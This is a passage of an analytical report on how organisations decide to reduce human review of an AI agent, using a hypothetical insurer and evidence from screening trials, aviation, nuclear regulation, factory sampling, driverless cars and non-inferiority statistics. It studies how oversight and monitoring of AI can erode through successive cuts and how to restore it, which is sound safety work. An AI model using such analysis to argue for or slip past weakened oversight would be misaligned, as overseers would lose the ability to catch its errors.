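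A later study reached a more favourable result with a weaker design. Duru, Brusman Lovins and Lovins (2020), in *Does Reducing Supervision for Low-risk Probationers Jeopardize Community Safety?*, compared 665 people on low-risk caseloads with 2,334 low-risk people on regular ones. Within 18 months, police had rearrested 7% of those on low-risk caseloads and 10% of those on regular ones. But the department had not assigned people at random, and the groups differed in sex, race and criminal history. People could also join a low-risk caseload at any time in their first year, so some who got into trouble early may never have had the chance to join one.

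### Where AI deployments differ

In the three main trials, someone still checked every scan, visited the research sites and met the probationers. The organisations also kept fuller checks for the cases they considered most dangerous. MASAI sent the highest-scoring scans to two radiologists, ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, and Philadelphia reduced supervision only for people with a low forecast risk. None of these trials supports leaving most cases unread, as the insurer proposes, or reading fewer than one in ten thousand, as OpenAI does with its internal coding trajectories. If the insurer had people read a random sample of its 80,000 unflagged claims, its plan would be closer to what ADAMON tested.

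All three trials also had a measure of harm that did not depend on the checks they reduced. A missed breast cancer usually becomes apparent, and police arrest people whether or not a probation officer has seen them recently. The violations in ADAMON were easy to overlook and left no such record, so its researchers paid for 523 auditor-days to look for them. An AI agent's mistakes are often as easy to overlook, so an organisation that reduces oversight of an agent will usually have to pay for audits too.

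The time needed to get results is a greater problem for AI than it was for these trials. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. Breast cancer changed little in those years, but the software changed much more, and general-purpose agents change faster than mammography AI.

The harms in these trials were also mostly separate events, whereas a single fault in an AI agent can affect every claim at once. MASAI included 105,915 women but tested only one version of one AI system.

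## How do safety-critical industries decide that a safeguard can go?

When airlines and nuclear plants want to relax a safeguard, they can't count crashes and meltdowns the way researchers in breast screening and probation could count missed cancers and arrests. Their regulators mostly look at the steps that lead to an accident, such as how often engines stop or how long a pilot takes to notice that a colleague is ill. Factory inspectors and driverless-car companies can count some failures, and both work under rules for restoring a safeguard when results worsen.

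### One pilot at the controls instead of two

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise phase of long flights alone, for up to two and a half hours, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept this only if it were at least as safe as having two pilots on duty, and it commissioned a study to find out. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The proposal failed because its supporters lacked this evidence, even though the study did not show that more people would die. A non-inferiority test applies the same rule, but with a numerical margin, which nobody had set here.

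Rutten and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 25 scenarios, from routine radio calls to engine failure. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Five hazards decided the result:

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no equipment that could match a person at this. A co-pilot can notice sweating or an illogical input and ask a question. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.
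- **Sleep inertia.** Grogginess after waking can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.
- **Fatigue.** In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Cross-checks.** One solo pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace these checks.
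- **Physical needs.** The solo pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

One simulator result that seemed to favour the proposal is weak evidence about how crews would handle an engine fire that starts while one pilot is asleep. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

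Manufacturers also gave the researchers no details of the systems that would monitor the solo pilot, so nobody could estimate how often the new arrangement would fail to cope with an incapacitated pilot.

There is much more evidence about the present safeguard, the second pilot. A companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. This puts the chance that a second pilot fails to cope below about 6%, with 95% confidence. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The comparison between the two kinds of flight is rough, because the aircraft differ and accident records may omit solo pilots who recovered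 in time.

Regulators already let one pilot fly some small jets. According to the companion study, this is partly because a crash would kill fewer people. Large airliners can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers, so far more people would die at the same crash rate.

EASA now plans to evaluate new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots on duty. It will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety. The insurer could likewise run its automated monitor alongside its reviewers before removing any.

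### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

US airlines need special approval to fly a twin-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can maintain on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *AC 120-42B* (2008) calls these flights extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA began allowing them in 1985 as a closely monitored exception (FAA, 2003).

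Aviation regulators want to prevent the loss of both engines over an ocean, but they count shutdowns of single engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires the world fleet of an aircraft and engine combination to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, unless the manufacturer can show compensating factors. The fleet's average shutdown rate over 12 months then determines how far from an airport the aircraft may fly.

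| Longest diversion | Maximum in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with corrective actions that would reduce it to 0.02 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 |

A simple model shows why single shutdowns are informative. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and T the length of the diversion in hours. One of the two engines stops at a rate of 2r per flight hour, and the other then stops during the diversion with probability of about rT. If the failures are independent, the rate of losing both is

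2r × rT = 2r²T

At 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a three-hour diversion, a twin-engine aircraft would have 2.4 double engine failures per billion flight hours. If the shutdown rate were halved, the aircraft could fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

The model fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as contaminated fuel or a maintenance mistake repeated on each. The FAA therefore requires more than a low rate of engine shutdowns. The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its crew must show in a test flight that they can divert safely with one engine out and other serious failures. The manufacturer must also list every engine shutdown or loss of power and correct its cause.

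However, the manufacturer need not correct a cause that it can't identify or feasibly fix, or any cause if the fleet already meets the 0.02 or 0.01 limit. So if the overall rate is low enough, the manufacturer could leave a rare cause uncorrected even though it might affect both engines, unless another safety rule covers it.

The minimum record is also too small to estimate the shutdown rate precisely. A fleet that flies 250,000 engine-hours in a year at exactly the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours has five shutdowns. The 95% interval for a count of five extends to almost 12, so the true rate could be more than twice the limit. A non-inferiority test would compare the upper end of the interval with the limit, whereas the FAA compares the average and relies on the engineering evidence to address the remaining uncertainty.

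Regulators have also extended permission in steps. Under an earlier FAA procedure, approval for 180 minutes normally required at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes. Manufacturers can now use analysis and extensive testing to qualify a new aircraft before it has any service record. After one of these tests, engineers completely dismantle the propulsion system and inspect the parts. A combined method requires some testing and at least 15,000 engine-hours of service.

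Design approval alone doesn't allow an airline to fly these routes. The fleet must also stay reliable after approval. CustomsMobile, which reproduces the federal regulations, lists the limit on the shutdown rate as 0.02 for approvals up to 180 minutes, once airlines have completed any required corrective actions, and generally 0.01 beyond that. But the rate is a 12-month average, so it responds slowly. If a new fault raised a fleet's shutdown rate from 0.01 to 0.03, the average would take six months to reach 0.02. Investigators could act sooner only if they noticed the fault from individual shutdowns.

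### Testing nuclear equipment less often

Nuclear plants have pumps, valves and generators that stand idle until an emergency. Operators test them regularly, and many want to test them less often. Testing less often saves work, but a hidden fault can go unnoticed for longer.

Suppose a backup pump develops such a fault at a rate of λ per year and operators test it every τ years. A fault appears on average halfway between tests, so the pump is out of order for about λτ/2 of the time. With one fault in ten years, that share is 0.42% under monthly tests and 1.25% under quarterly tests. Suppose also that the plant needs the pump once in 50 years and that, without it, the remaining safeguards fail to protect the reactor core one time in 200. The longer interval adds

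0.02 × (0.0125 − 0.0042) × 0.005 = 0.0000008

cases of core damage a year, or about 0.8 in a million. This is a small piece of an event tree, and engineers can test its assumptions separately.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives limits for such increases.

| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Commission's approach |
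|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The corresponding limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. In the example, the longer test interval falls in the top row. The middle row combines a margin with a ceiling on total risk, so a plant that is already dangerous can't remove another safeguard if doing so would raise risk moderately. The insurer's margin has no such ceiling, so a cut that added 80 harmful errors a month could pass even if the agent already made far too many.

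The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares these limits with average estimates of risk, which leaves out some of the uncertainty. It also describes the boundaries between the rows as approximate. To compensate, it also requires a proposed change to comply with existing regulations unless the plant requests an exemption, keep adequate safety margins, and maintain defence in depth. The plant must then monitor the results.

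Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the damage. At a nuclear plant, these include robust equipment, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building and emergency plans for the people nearby. The NRC values this approach partly because it protects against failures that nobody has foreseen and that are therefore missing from risk calculations. In its guide, the NRC warns plants against relying too much on procedures to compensate for weaker equipment, and acknowledges that analysts can't yet explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects risk.

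### Keeping track of several changes

Changes that each add less than one core-damage event in a million reactor-years can add up. A plant starting at 5 in 100,000 could make 55 changes that each add 0.9 in a million and still be below 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore expects plants to track the cumulative effect. The risk model should include earlier changes, and an application should report the effect of any approved or pending changes that the model leaves out.

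When a plant requests several changes together, the guide also limits which increases in risk it may offset with improvements. The plant should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, with an improvement that helps only in an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The insurer would face a similar choice if it wanted to accept an increase in everyday errors in return for better protection against a bulk cancellation.

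The NRC's companion guide, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), applies the same five principles to changes in test intervals and in how long equipment may stay out of service. The 2021 revision still covers test intervals. Under the guide, plants should introduce such changes gradually when the uncertainty is high or when the changes affect equipment across the plant. They should then track whether the equipment stays as reliable as they assumed, find the cause of any serious failure and correct it in time.

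Plants can move their test intervals into a programme that they control and then change them without asking the NRC to approve each change. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, reports that more than 80% of the operating fleet had adopted this programme. Plants had made more than 270 changes under it, including 14 at the Byron plant. The industry had resisted an attempt to require a further formal review of these changes, and the NRC agreed that they did not need one.

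Letting a nuclear plant judge its own reductions in safeguards saves the regulator work, but the plant benefits from those reductions. The NRC limits the risk by approving the method in advance, and plants must keep their monitoring results available for inspectors, although they don't have to submit them. An AI company that sets its own review levels without an approved method has the same conflict of interest but lacks these controls.

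The rules may soon become more flexible. In July the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing and safety oversight. Power Magazine reports that the package would widen the use of risk-informed methods and update the controls on changes to a plant's licence.

### Factory inspection that tightens automatically

Factories that buy parts in batches often inspect a random sample of each batch. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for this kind of sampling, tells inspectors when to change how strict they are. Its 1999 edition has the following rules:

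- **Normal to reduced inspection:** The supplier must earn a score of at least 30. Each good batch adds two or three points, depending on the sampling plan, and a poor one resets the score to zero. Production must also be steady, and the authority in charge must agree.
- **Reduced to normal:** Inspectors return to normal as soon as one batch fails or production becomes irregular.
- **Normal to tightened:** Inspectors tighten their checks if two of any five consecutive batches fail, or two of fewer than five.
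- **Tightened to normal:** Five consecutive batches must pass.
- **Tightened to suspended:** If five batches fail in total under tightened inspection, inspectors stop accepting batches until the supplier improves.

A supplier needs at least ten good batches to earn lighter inspection and can lose it after a single failure. Normal inspection then resumes without a new trial or a debate about whether to keep the savings.

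The insurer could treat each day's 3,300 or so claims as a batch. Suppose that under reduced inspection auditors check 80 claims a day, and normal inspection returns if they find two or more harmful errors in a day. If the harm rate jumped from 0.4% to 1.0%, each day would have about a 19% chance of triggering the return, which would take five days on average. If the rate rose by only the full margin, to 0.5%, the daily chance would rise from about 4% to 6%. The rule can therefore detect a large rise in the harm rate quickly, but it barely distinguishes a cut in inspection that leaves the rate unchanged from one that raises it by the full margin.

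The method is useless for an error that occurs once in ten million claims. It also assumes that inspectors can recognise a defect when they look at it. If auditors need three months to find out whether a refusal was wrong, the insurer would restore oversight three months late.

### Taking the safety driver out of the car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them for public use. Under the rules it adopted in 2018, a company that wanted to test without a driver had to certify that it had already tested the cars in conditions like those they would meet on the road. The company also needed a way for a remote operator to communicate with the car and a plan for dealing with police and emergency crews. The rules did not require the company to show that its cars would stay below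 a maximum crash rate.

The company therefore makes much of the judgement itself. Waymo says it decides when its software is ready using methods including hazard analysis, road tests and simulated conflicts. In the simulations, it compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but like Waymo's crash statistics, the comparison leaves out the safety driver the company wants to remove.

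A regulator can suspend a permit quickly. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use but let it continue testing with safety drivers, which restored the safeguard that the permits had removed.

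The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. A regulator that depends on a company for video and crash reports cannot restore oversight until the company discloses what went wrong. The insurer's customers have the same problem if only the insurer can see which refusals were mistaken.

### What the five decisions have in common

The table summarises what each industry uses in place of a trial that counts catastrophes, and how the safeguard comes back.

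| Safeguard | Main evidence for relaxing it | Who judges | How the safeguard returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot on duty | Simulators, surveys and hazard analysis | EASA | The solo pilot wakes the other, who may need 35 minutes to recover |
| Airport within 60 minutes | Engine shutdowns and engineering tests | FAA | Correction of faults if the fleet's rate rises |
| Frequent nuclear tests | Calculated risk of core damage | Plant, using a method the NRC has approved | Monitoring and corrective action |
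| Full factory sampling | Defects in earlier batches | Inspectors and the authority in charge | Automatically, after one failed batch |
| Safety driver | Road tests and simulation | Company, with a state permit | Suspension of the permit |

Only factory inspectors have a fully automatic rule for restoring the safeguard, and they also see failures most often. In the other industries, someone has to decide that a problem is serious enough to bring the safeguard back. This makes sense when one event could have many explanations, but it lets an organisation that benefits from lighter oversight argue for waiting.

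Restoring oversight also requires people and equipment that can resume the work. Cruise could put drivers back in its cars, and a nuclear plant can return to monthly tests. An insurer that has dismissed its reviewers might need months to hire and train replacements, even if its switching rule requires review to resume sooner.

### What depends on how machines fail

The ETOPS limits are informative because engineers know how an engine shutdown can lead to a crash. After one shutdown, a twin-engine aircraft has only one engine left. Wrongly refusing one insurance claim isn't a step toward a wrongful bulk cancellation, so the insurer can't use everyday errors in the same way to judge the risk of one.

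Physical separation also makes failures more independent. The FAA can require three separate power sources and check that they are separate. Running AI models in different buildings doesn't remove the blind spots they share, so the insurer can't multiply their failure rates as the ETOPS model does.

Regular tests work for a standby pump because it can develop a fault after one test, and the next test will find it. An unchanged AI agent doesn't wear out, so if it passes a set of test claims this month, it will probably pass the same set next month, even if it has a serious fault that those claims don't trigger. For AI, varied tests matter more than frequent ones, except after an update, when the insurer needs to repeat them.

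Aviation regulators control updates more tightly than AI developers usually do. The FAA ties ETOPS approval to a documented configuration and set of maintenance procedures. The companion study by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describes a similar condition for small jets with one pilot, where operators need the authority's approval to significantly change the cockpit equipment, apart from permitted exceptions. Millions of past flight hours are useful evidence about the next flight because it uses much the same machine.

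Engineers can often trace an engine shutdown to a broken part and replace it. A developer who retrains a model to remove one kind of error may not know why the error occurred, and the retraining can change the model's other behaviour. Correcting an AI agent therefore requires a wider set of new tests than replacing a part does.

Other features of these rules don't depend on physics. Any organisation can put the burden of proof on the person who wants to reduce oversight, try a new safeguard before removing the old one, set a ceiling on total risk and agree in advance on when to restore oversight. Defence in depth may even be more valuable for AI, because it doesn't require engineers to predict every way the system can fail.

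Of the five cases, the second pilot's work is most like that of the insurer's reviewers. The pilot and the reviewers both check the decisions of a capable colleague or system that is usually right, and may notice a problem that nobody thought to put on a checklist. EASA's researchers found no adequate replacement for this work, even though they had a well-documented job to study, decades of accident records and realistic simulators.

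## Can many acceptable losses add up to a large one?

When a lighter oversight arrangement passes its test, it usually becomes the standard against which the next, still lighter one is tested. If each arrangement is slightly worse than the one before, most of the protection can disappear without any single cut exceeding its margin. Statisticians call this biocreep. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, described how a slightly inferior drug becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, and so on until the comparators work no better than a placebo. They thought researchers could easily avoid the problem by always comparing a new drug with the best existing one.

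Fleming was more worried, and warned that generous margins could let ineffective drugs onto the market after two or three generations of trials. One example is antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells. The first, amphotericin B, won approval in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A reformulated version later matched its success rate of 49%. The next drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the reformulated version, and the 95% interval for the loss ran from 0.1 to 12 percentage points. A committee advising the FDA found this evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug would then have needed only to come within 15 points of voriconazole.

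### From full review to none in six cuts

Suppose the insurer cuts its review six times, each time with a margin of 0.1 percentage points measured from the last arrangement it accepted. In the worst case, the harm rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5% after the first cut and reaches 1.0% after the sixth. That is the same rate as with no review, and it means 600 more harmful errors a month than before the first cut. A trial of abolishing review in one step would almost certainly have failed, because the increase is six times the margin.

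A relative margin of 25% could erase the benefit of review sooner, because the margin grows with the harm that earlier cuts have added. Four cuts could raise the harm rate to 0.98%, and a fifth could raise it to 1.22%, which is worse than no review. If each cut instead had to preserve 80% of the remaining benefit, the benefit would never reach zero, but only 26% of the original benefit might be left after six cuts.

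### How likely is the worst case?

A cut that adds exactly 0.1 points has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that six such cuts all pass at the first attempt is about one in four billion. Cuts that add less pass much more often. The table shows the chance that the first cut passes, for two sizes of trial, and the harm rate after six cuts that each add the same amount.

| True increase from each cut (points) | Chance of passing, 100,000 claims per group | Chance of passing, 500,000 claims per group | Harm rate after six cuts |
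|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | over 99% | 0.40% |
| 0.02 | 80% | over 99% | 0.52% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 97% | 0.70% |
| 0.08 | 10% | 33% | 0.88% |
| 0.10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.00% |

The more realistic danger is a series of cuts that each cause a loss of about half the margin. With 100,000 claims in each group, six cuts that each lose 0.05 points would all pass only about 0.1% of the time. With 500,000 in each group, all six would pass about 60% of the time. Each pass would be correct, because each loss is smaller than the margin, but together the cuts would remove half of what review achieves. Larger trials make this outcome more likely because they are better at confirming that a loss is smaller than the margin.

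Poorly run trials add a different risk. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that if 10% of participants in each group switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also calculate that if 30% switch in each of four successive trials, and each new treatment is ten points less effective than the last, the fourth treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the standard despite being 40 points worse than the original. With full adherence and a 2.5% chance of a false pass at each step, that chance would be about four in ten million. An insurer whose reviewers keep reading claims they are supposed to skip would have the same problem.

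### Are the candidates worse to begin with?

Creep also depends on which treatments people choose to test. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate which treatments would pass. When half of the candidates were truly worse than the standard treatment, an average of 36% of those that passed were worse. When 69% of the candidates were worse, 52% of those that passed were worse. The trials filtered out some of the worse treatments, but the proportion that remained among those that passed still depended heavily on the proportion among the candidates.

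Results from real drug trials are more reassuring. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) pooled 175 comparisons from 170 trials. Among the 130 new treatments that passed, the average risk of a bad outcome was 0.995 times the risk under the standard treatment (95% interval 0.983 to 1.006), although the typical margin allowed a 31% increase. Unpublished failures may have made the new treatments look better than they were, but the result is still evidence against a steady decline in the effectiveness of medical treatments.

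It is weaker evidence about oversight. A new drug may be better than the old one, and its developer usually hopes it will be. Fewer checks rarely catch more errors unless the organisation also adds something, such as the AI support in the Swedish screening trial. Most cuts in review that add nothing are therefore likely to be at least slightly worse than the arrangement they replace.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated this situation among others. Each chain began with an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's benefit. They ran 1,000 chains for each set of conditions and counted how many led to approval of an ineffective drug, meaning one with almost no advantage over a placebo.

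When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, creep was rare, and at most 6.0% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug under any of the conditions tested. When the drugs' effects declined steadily because a smaller share of patients in each successive trial could benefit, the figure rose to as much as 16.3%. Recording five times as many events in each trial reduced it only to 10.2%, since a larger trial does not correct an outdated estimate of the comparator's benefit.

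Approvals of ineffective drugs were most common when the effects declined and the new drugs also tended to be slightly worse than the current standard. Under one set of these conditions, 23.3% of chains included such an approval. No chains did when the new drugs stayed about as good as they had been at the start. Successive oversight cuts resemble the 23.3% case because each proposal removes a little more from the last accepted arrangement, while the agent and the reviewers also change.

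These results cast doubt on the easy solution that D'Agostino and colleagues proposed. In most of the simulations, each trial already compared the new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated benefit. But a drug may look best only because chance inflated its trial result. In one set of chains, the first drug's true benefit was about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. Its estimated benefit averaged 0.66 in chains where an ineffective drug was later approved and 0.55 in the others. Similarly, if the insurer overestimates how many errors full review prevents, it may set every later margin too wide.

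### Retries and lucky winners

Letting an insurer try again after a failed trial weakens the 2.5% rule. A cut that adds exactly 0.1 points has a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent trials, and a better than even chance of passing at least one of 28. With 100,000 claims per group, a cut that adds 0.05 points has a 40% chance of passing a single trial and a 79% chance of passing at least one of three.

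Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. Suppose the insurer tests ten review rules in separate trials of that size, and each truly adds 0.05 points, or 50 errors a month. Because of chance variation, the rule that looks best will appear, on average, to add only about 0.005 points, or 5 errors a month. A manager who adopts it will think it nearly harmless. The insurer would need to test that rule again in a new trial to get an unbiased estimate.

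Organisations can also make many decisions in parallel. Taneja and Weber consider an operator who decides separately, for each of 100 combinations of action and resource, whether an AI agent has earned permission to act alone. Each decision has a 5% error rate. They calculate that the operator would grant about five permissions by mistake, and that the chance of at least one mistake is 99.4%. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the agent is too unreliable in all 100 cases. If it were too unreliable in only ten, the chance of at least one mistake would still be 40%.

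### Cutting two safeguards at once

Losses can add up dangerously when the insurer successively cuts different safeguards that protect the same claims. Parallel cuts to different kinds of claims don't add up in the same way. If the insurer divides its claims into six groups and accepts 0.1 points of extra harm in each, the overall harm rate also rises by 0.1 points.

Suppose reviewers and an automated monitor both check every claim and catch the same 60% of the agent's errors. One team tests removing the reviewers and finds that the harm rate stays at 0.4%, because the monitor still catches those errors. Another team tests removing the monitor and finds the same, because the reviewers are still there. If the insurer then removes both, the harm rate rises to 1.0%, even though both trials were correct in finding no loss.

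Testing the cuts one after the other would prevent this, because the second trial would run without the first safeguard. The teams could also run one trial with four groups: both safeguards, reviewers only, monitor only and neither. This would take twice as many claims as a two-group trial with groups of the same size, and some customers would temporarily have no protection.

### Approval rules for software that keeps changing

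Acceptable losses can add up faster in medical AI, because manufacturers can update software far more often than a company can develop a drug. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without a separate review each time if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined what such a procedure should contain.

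They simulated software that detects a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if, compared with the previous version, it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. A series of acceptable updates could still make the software worse on both measures. For example, one update might lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 of specificity, and the next might lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 of sensitivity. Both would be acceptable, but together they would leave the software 1.25 points worse on each measure.

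Feng and colleagues compared three simple policies. "Blind" approves every update. "Reset" tests each update against the last approved version, as the insurer did in its six cuts. "Baseline" tests each update against the original version. They also designed two policies that limit mistakes over a long series of updates.

The first is named after the Bad Approval Count (BAC), the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. It works as follows:

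1. The manufacturer proposes an update, and the policy tests it on data collected after the proposal, so the developer can't have trained the update on the test data.
2. The policy compares the update with every version it has approved, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. An update has to pass every comparison, so the extra comparisons don't give it extra chances to pass by luck.
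3. Each proposal uses part of an error budget. In the simulations, the error rates of all proposals within a window of 15 time steps could add up to no more than 20%, which leaves a little over 1% for each if there is one per step.
4. When a proposal's tests drop out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again.

Every approved version must be within the margin of all earlier ones, so total losses can't exceed one margin, apart from testing errors. Under this policy, the insurer's six cuts together could add no more than 0.1 points.

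The second policy controls the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR). It uses the same comparisons but gives the manufacturer more error budget for real progress. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the last benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. The policy limits bad approvals in proportion to the number of benchmarks. Feng and colleagues chose to count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally good versions.

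The table shows the sensitivity of the approved software in three simulations. The specificity results were almost the same.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, updates get steadily worse | Final sensitivity, updates improve and decline in turn | Average sensitivity, updates improve quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
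| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When updates got steadily worse, Reset approved about nine of them and lost a total of seven points of sensitivity, more than the margin allowed for any single update. Baseline stopped that decline but did badly when the updates first improved and then fluctuated. Even after the software had become much better than the original, Baseline would approve any update that beat the original, including one that lost most of the improvement. An insurer that always compared its arrangement with the one it had years ago could lose later improvements in the same way.

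BAC and BABR did well in both cases, but they were slower to approve good updates. When every update was a large improvement, the software's average sensitivity was about two points lower under BAC than under Reset. If the insurer is similarly slow to approve an acceptable cut in oversight, it keeps paying reviewers it could have moved to other work.

All these results assume that the patients and the data stay much the same. In another simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 63.3%, whereas the original version would have ended at 77.3% without updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy.

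### When the old agent no longer exists

That condition is hard to meet for AI oversight. Within a year the insurer might replace its agent, update its monitor and change the rule for which claims people read. It could no longer compare a new arrangement with the original one, because the developer has withdrawn the original agent, so it would have to choose between two substitutes.

One is a fixed number, such as a promise that the harm rate will never exceed 0.5%, the original 0.4% plus one margin. This limit stays meaningful to customers whatever software the insurer uses, but it can hide how much harm the cuts in review have caused. Suppose a new agent makes harmful errors on only 0.4% of claims, and reviewers would still catch 60% of them. Full review would leave a harm rate of 0.16%. With no review the rate would be 0.4%, which keeps the promise, but customers would suffer 240 errors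 a month that full review would have prevented. Customers who accepted 100 additional errors a month in exchange for lighter review did not agree to accept 240, though the insurer could argue that they are no worse off than before.

The other substitute is full review of the current agent. The insurer keeps fully reviewing a random share of claims, called the retained sample, and compares the rest with it. This measures how much harm the cuts in review now add, but it doesn't limit total harm. If a faulty update made the agent harmfully wrong on 5% of claims, full review would leave 2.0% of claims harmfully wrong, and a slightly lighter arrangement could pass at 2.05%. An insurer that wants to prevent both kinds of decline therefore needs the fixed ceiling and the retained sample.

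Full review can also get worse if the few reviewers who remain lose their skill. Almost any lighter arrangement would then look non-inferior to it. The insurer can check for this by planting errors in the retained sample.

### What the remedies cost

*A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original comparator. For the insurer, the equivalent is to use full review as a fixed baseline for every new arrangement. If it keeps 10% of claims under full review, people read an extra 8,000 claims a month, which costs $40,000, or a tenth of what the cut saves. The sample would take just over six months to reach the 62,500 claims that a test needs. The audits would again cost $6.25 million, and the cut saves $4.8 million a year. The insurer could afford a test every three years, or every year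 if it audited only the unflagged claims that the cut affects.

**A total harm budget.** The insurer could limit the total harm added by all its cuts to 0.1 points. Dividing this equally among six cuts would give each a margin of about 0.017 points. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, each trial would need 36 times as many claims, or 2.25 million in each group, which is almost four years of the insurer's business. Testing the combined effect of all cuts so far against full review takes far fewer claims, because the margin is the whole 0.1 points. The tests still need more claims as the cuts use up the budget. If earlier cuts have added 0.05 points, even a new cut that adds no harm needs about 266,000 claims in each group.

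The budget can also be a number of errors. For operators who need a limit on failures per quarter, Taneja and Weber advise working backwards from that limit to the evidence required. A budget of 300 additional errors a quarter equals 0.1 points at the insurer's present volume. If claims doubled, the same budget would equal 0.05 points, and the insurer would have to restore some review or get its customers to agree to a larger budget.

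**An error budget across tests.** To keep the chance of any wrongful pass in six trials below 2.5%, the insurer could allow each trial a chance of about 0.42%. Each trial would then need about 96,000 claims in each group instead of 62,500. With a hundred trials, each would need about 149,000 per group, so this protection requires fewer extra claims than a smaller margin would. But it limits only wrongful passes, not the total loss from six cuts that each add 0.05 points and rightly pass.

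**Testing several levels in one trial.** Researchers who test one shorter course of antibiotics after another may accept a small loss of effectiveness each time, and these losses can add up. To avoid this, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the durations in one trial and fitting a curve to the results. *Randomized clinical trials to identify optimal antibiotic treatment duration* gives a tuberculosis example in which 700 patients are split equally among seven durations of a new regimen, from 14 to 26 weeks. The insurer could similarly assign claims to several levels of review and compare each level with full review. Some customers would get a level that later proves unacceptable, and the results would apply only to the current agent.

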